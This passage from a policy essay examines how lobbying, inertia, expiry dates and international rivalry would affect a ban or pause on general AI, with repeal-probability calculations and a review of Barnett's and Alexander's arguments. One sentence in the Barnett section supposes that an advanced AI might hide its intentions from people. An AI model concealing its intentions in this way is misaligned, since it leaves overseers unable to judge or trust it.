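Gunnar Trumbull, a political scientist at Harvard Business School, goes further than Culpepper. His *Strength in Numbers* (2012) argues that diffuse interests, such as those of consumers, have often done well in Europe and the United States since the Second World War. Companies organise easily and consumers badly, but people suspect companies of being selfish, while a politician can defend a policy that helps consumers without embarrassment. Activists, officials and some companies therefore form what Trumbull calls legitimacy coalitions, which present a policy as good for the public, and the consumers themselves may do very little.

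Companies know this, and look for allies whom the public will trust. In one of the fights that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, telephone companies wanted Congress to abolish a 3 per cent tax on calls. They paid for the whole campaign and recruited dozens of citizen groups, including organisations for Mexican Americans, who had unusually high long-distance bills. A member of the coalition said it had to "put a human face on this". The groups did want the tax abolished, but the campaign failed.

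Trumbull's argument explains why state AI laws could survive a campaign by much richer opponents. It is less useful for predicting who would win a fight over a ban on general AI, because both sides could claim to represent the public. The ban's defenders would speak for everyone who might die in a catastrophe, while its opponents would speak for those who might die of a disease. Which claim people believed would depend partly on how recently AI had caused a serious accident.

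### The advantage of the policy already in place

Inertia makes a ban harder to pass, and harder to lift once it has passed. Most of the 98 policies were the same after four years, even though lobbyists on two-thirds of the issues had already been working on them for at least two years when the study began. When policies did change, the change was twice as likely to be significant as modest. A ban on general AI could therefore fail year after year and then pass suddenly.

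A restriction can outlast determined opposition from business. American farm groups have long wanted to sell freely to Cuba, and Baumgartner and colleagues report that their allies introduced a bill in every Congress from 2001 without coming close to passing it. Cuban Americans who supported the embargo were far fewer than the people who might gain from trade, but many of them lived in Florida, which could decide a presidential election. A licensing agency might last too. Groll and O'Halloran, summarising research on delegation, write that legislatures rarely take back powers they have given to agencies. But an agency can keep its powers and use them less strictly.

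If the ban has an expiry date, inertia works for the other side. Suppose that one ban has no expiry date and a 5 per cent chance of repeal each year. Another must win a renewal vote every five years, with a 70 per cent chance each time, and is safe between votes. After n years, the permanent ban is still in force with probability

0.95ⁿ,

and after k votes the renewable one is still in force with probability

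0.7ᵏ.

| Years since the ban began | Permanent ban still in force | Renewable ban still in force |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 70% |
| 10 | 60% | 49% |
| 20 | 36% | 24% |
| 30 | 21% | 12% |

The renewable ban would need a 77 per cent chance of renewal at each vote to be as likely as the permanent one to last 20 years. If opponents could also repeal it between votes, again with a 5 per cent chance each year, its chance of lasting 20 years would fall to about 9 per cent.

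A restriction with an expiry date can still last. Congress has renewed the Dickey amendment on embryo research every year since 1996. A restriction needs about a 98 per cent chance of renewal each time to have an even chance of surviving 30 annual votes. The Dickey amendment has survived because it is a clause in a large spending bill, so its opponents would have to make a special effort to remove it. Supporters who could get only a temporary ban on general AI should try to put its renewal in a similar bill.

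Expiry dates can also give defenders a break from lobbying. Baumgartner and colleagues found that lobbying sometimes stopped when the law prevented Congress from returning to an issue for several years. During such a pause, a small non-profit and Nvidia could both save money for the next vote.

### Why an old ban might be safer than a new one

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and real bans would differ in how likely they are to be repealed. If half had a 1 per cent yearly chance of repeal and half had a 9 per cent chance, the average would still be 5 per cent at the start. But 48 per cent of the bans would last 20 years, instead of 36 per cent, because those with the lower chance of repeal would make up a growing share of the survivors. Older bans would therefore be more likely to last. A new ban would have a 65 per cent chance of lasting ten years, while one that had already lasted ten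 would have a 75 per cent chance of lasting ten more.

The 98 issues show a similar decline. Policy changed on 30 of them in the first two years, or about 17 per cent a year, and on ten of the remaining 68 in the next two, or about 8 per cent a year. Some of the changes made rules stricter, and lobbyists were already working on every issue, so these are not repeal rates. But the decline suggests that policies that survive an early attack are harder to change than average.

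A ban on general AI might not follow this pattern. Repeal would become less likely as potential entrants gave up and data centre owners replaced their machines. But cheaper computing would make the ban harder to enforce and might make repeal more likely.

### Barnett's argument that a pause could become permanent

Matthew Barnett, who opposes a long pause, argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that one could happen almost by accident. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments could ban advanced AI, keep extending a temporary pause, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build it.

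The argument has three parts. First, nobody can prove that an advanced AI system is safe, because it might hide its intentions, so a pause that required proof might never end. Second, computers would keep improving during the pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities, which governments might be afraid to allow. Third, people who want a pause for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, would also defend it.

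Barnett admits that some moratoriums have ended quickly, such as the one scientists agreed to in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms and the US government's 2014 pause in funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous. Barnett contrasts these with the bans on human cloning, Germany's moratorium on nuclear power and the 1958 halt to nuclear tests.

The nuclear tests are a bad example, because the halt collapsed in 1961 and the 1963 treaty still allowed tests underground, though Barnett treats the halt as a moratorium that the treaty later made permanent. Cloning is a weak example, because few companies or governments would gain much from cloning people. Germany is a better example. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, its government announced a three-month moratorium, which became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Power companies had a great deal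 of money at stake and lost. But Germany had first decided to phase out nuclear power about a decade earlier, so the accident revived an old policy with many supporters.

### The argument that money and rivalry would end it

Many people who worry about AI expect the opposite. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander reviews a debate that included Barnett. He reports that most participants thought a pause would have to be temporary, because other countries could keep working and because better methods and cheaper hardware would eventually let people train powerful systems on a laptop. Nora Belrose, another participant, predicted that political pressure to lift a pause would grow as countries outside it caught up.

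Barnett agrees with much of this. He compares countries that might break a pause to tax havens, which persist because they profit from breaking ranks, and thinks a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state. His figures show how quickly enforcement could become difficult. If an international ban made computer hardware 11 times as expensive, and the price of computing halved every two and a half years, hardware would return to its old price in just under nine years. If better methods also halved, every nine months, the amount of computing needed to train a given system, the cost of training it would return to its old level in about two years. Methods would probably improve more slowly under a ban, because fewer people would be working on them.

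Alexander rejects the idea that only a police state could keep a ban in place. He points out that California has effectively banned building houses, which people a hundred years ago would have thought impossible. Developers would make a lot of money if they could build more, so this is good evidence that groups that stand to profit from lifting a ban do not always win. But homeowners who like the restrictions live nearby and vote, and California faces no military risk if Texas builds more houses, as a country that bans general AI might if a rival builds it.

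Both sides think restrictions could delay advanced AI. Alexander guesses that drastic limits on computing could delay the most advanced AI from 2040 to 2070 at the latest, far more than Barnett's ten years. David Manheim, who favours a pause until regulators are ready, said Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. They disagree mainly about whether governments would have the will to keep a pause going.

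The seven cases favour Barnett if one counts from the day each restriction began, since the supersonic ban has lasted 53 years and the crude export ban lasted 40. But they favour the other side if the count starts when a restriction began to cost somebody a lot of money. The export ban lasted about six years after shale drilling took off. The stem cell limits, which affected scientists immediately, lasted seven and a half years. Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 less than three years after the chip limits began. These shorter periods are the better comparison because a ban on general AI would be expensive from the start, although the current halt to nuclear tests shows that a government can make a restriction last longer by paying those who lose from it.

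Money alone is still a weak reason to expect a ban to end quickly, because it explained so little of the outcomes on the 98 issues. It is more dangerous to a ban when it helps interest groups persuade a president, who can loosen the rules without Congress's approval.

Rivalry is the stronger reason, since it helped end the first halt to nuclear tests in less than three years and would most threaten a ban in only one country.

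Barnett's range also takes into account the chance that governments impose restrictions at all. If a ban had the invented 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years, and heavy regulation did not have the same effect, the ban would need about a one-in-six chance of passing to produce even his lower figure of 10 per cent. His upper figure would require a chance of more than 80 per cent. A chance that high has been hard to believe since 2023, although legislators in Britain and the United States have now written bills for a ban.
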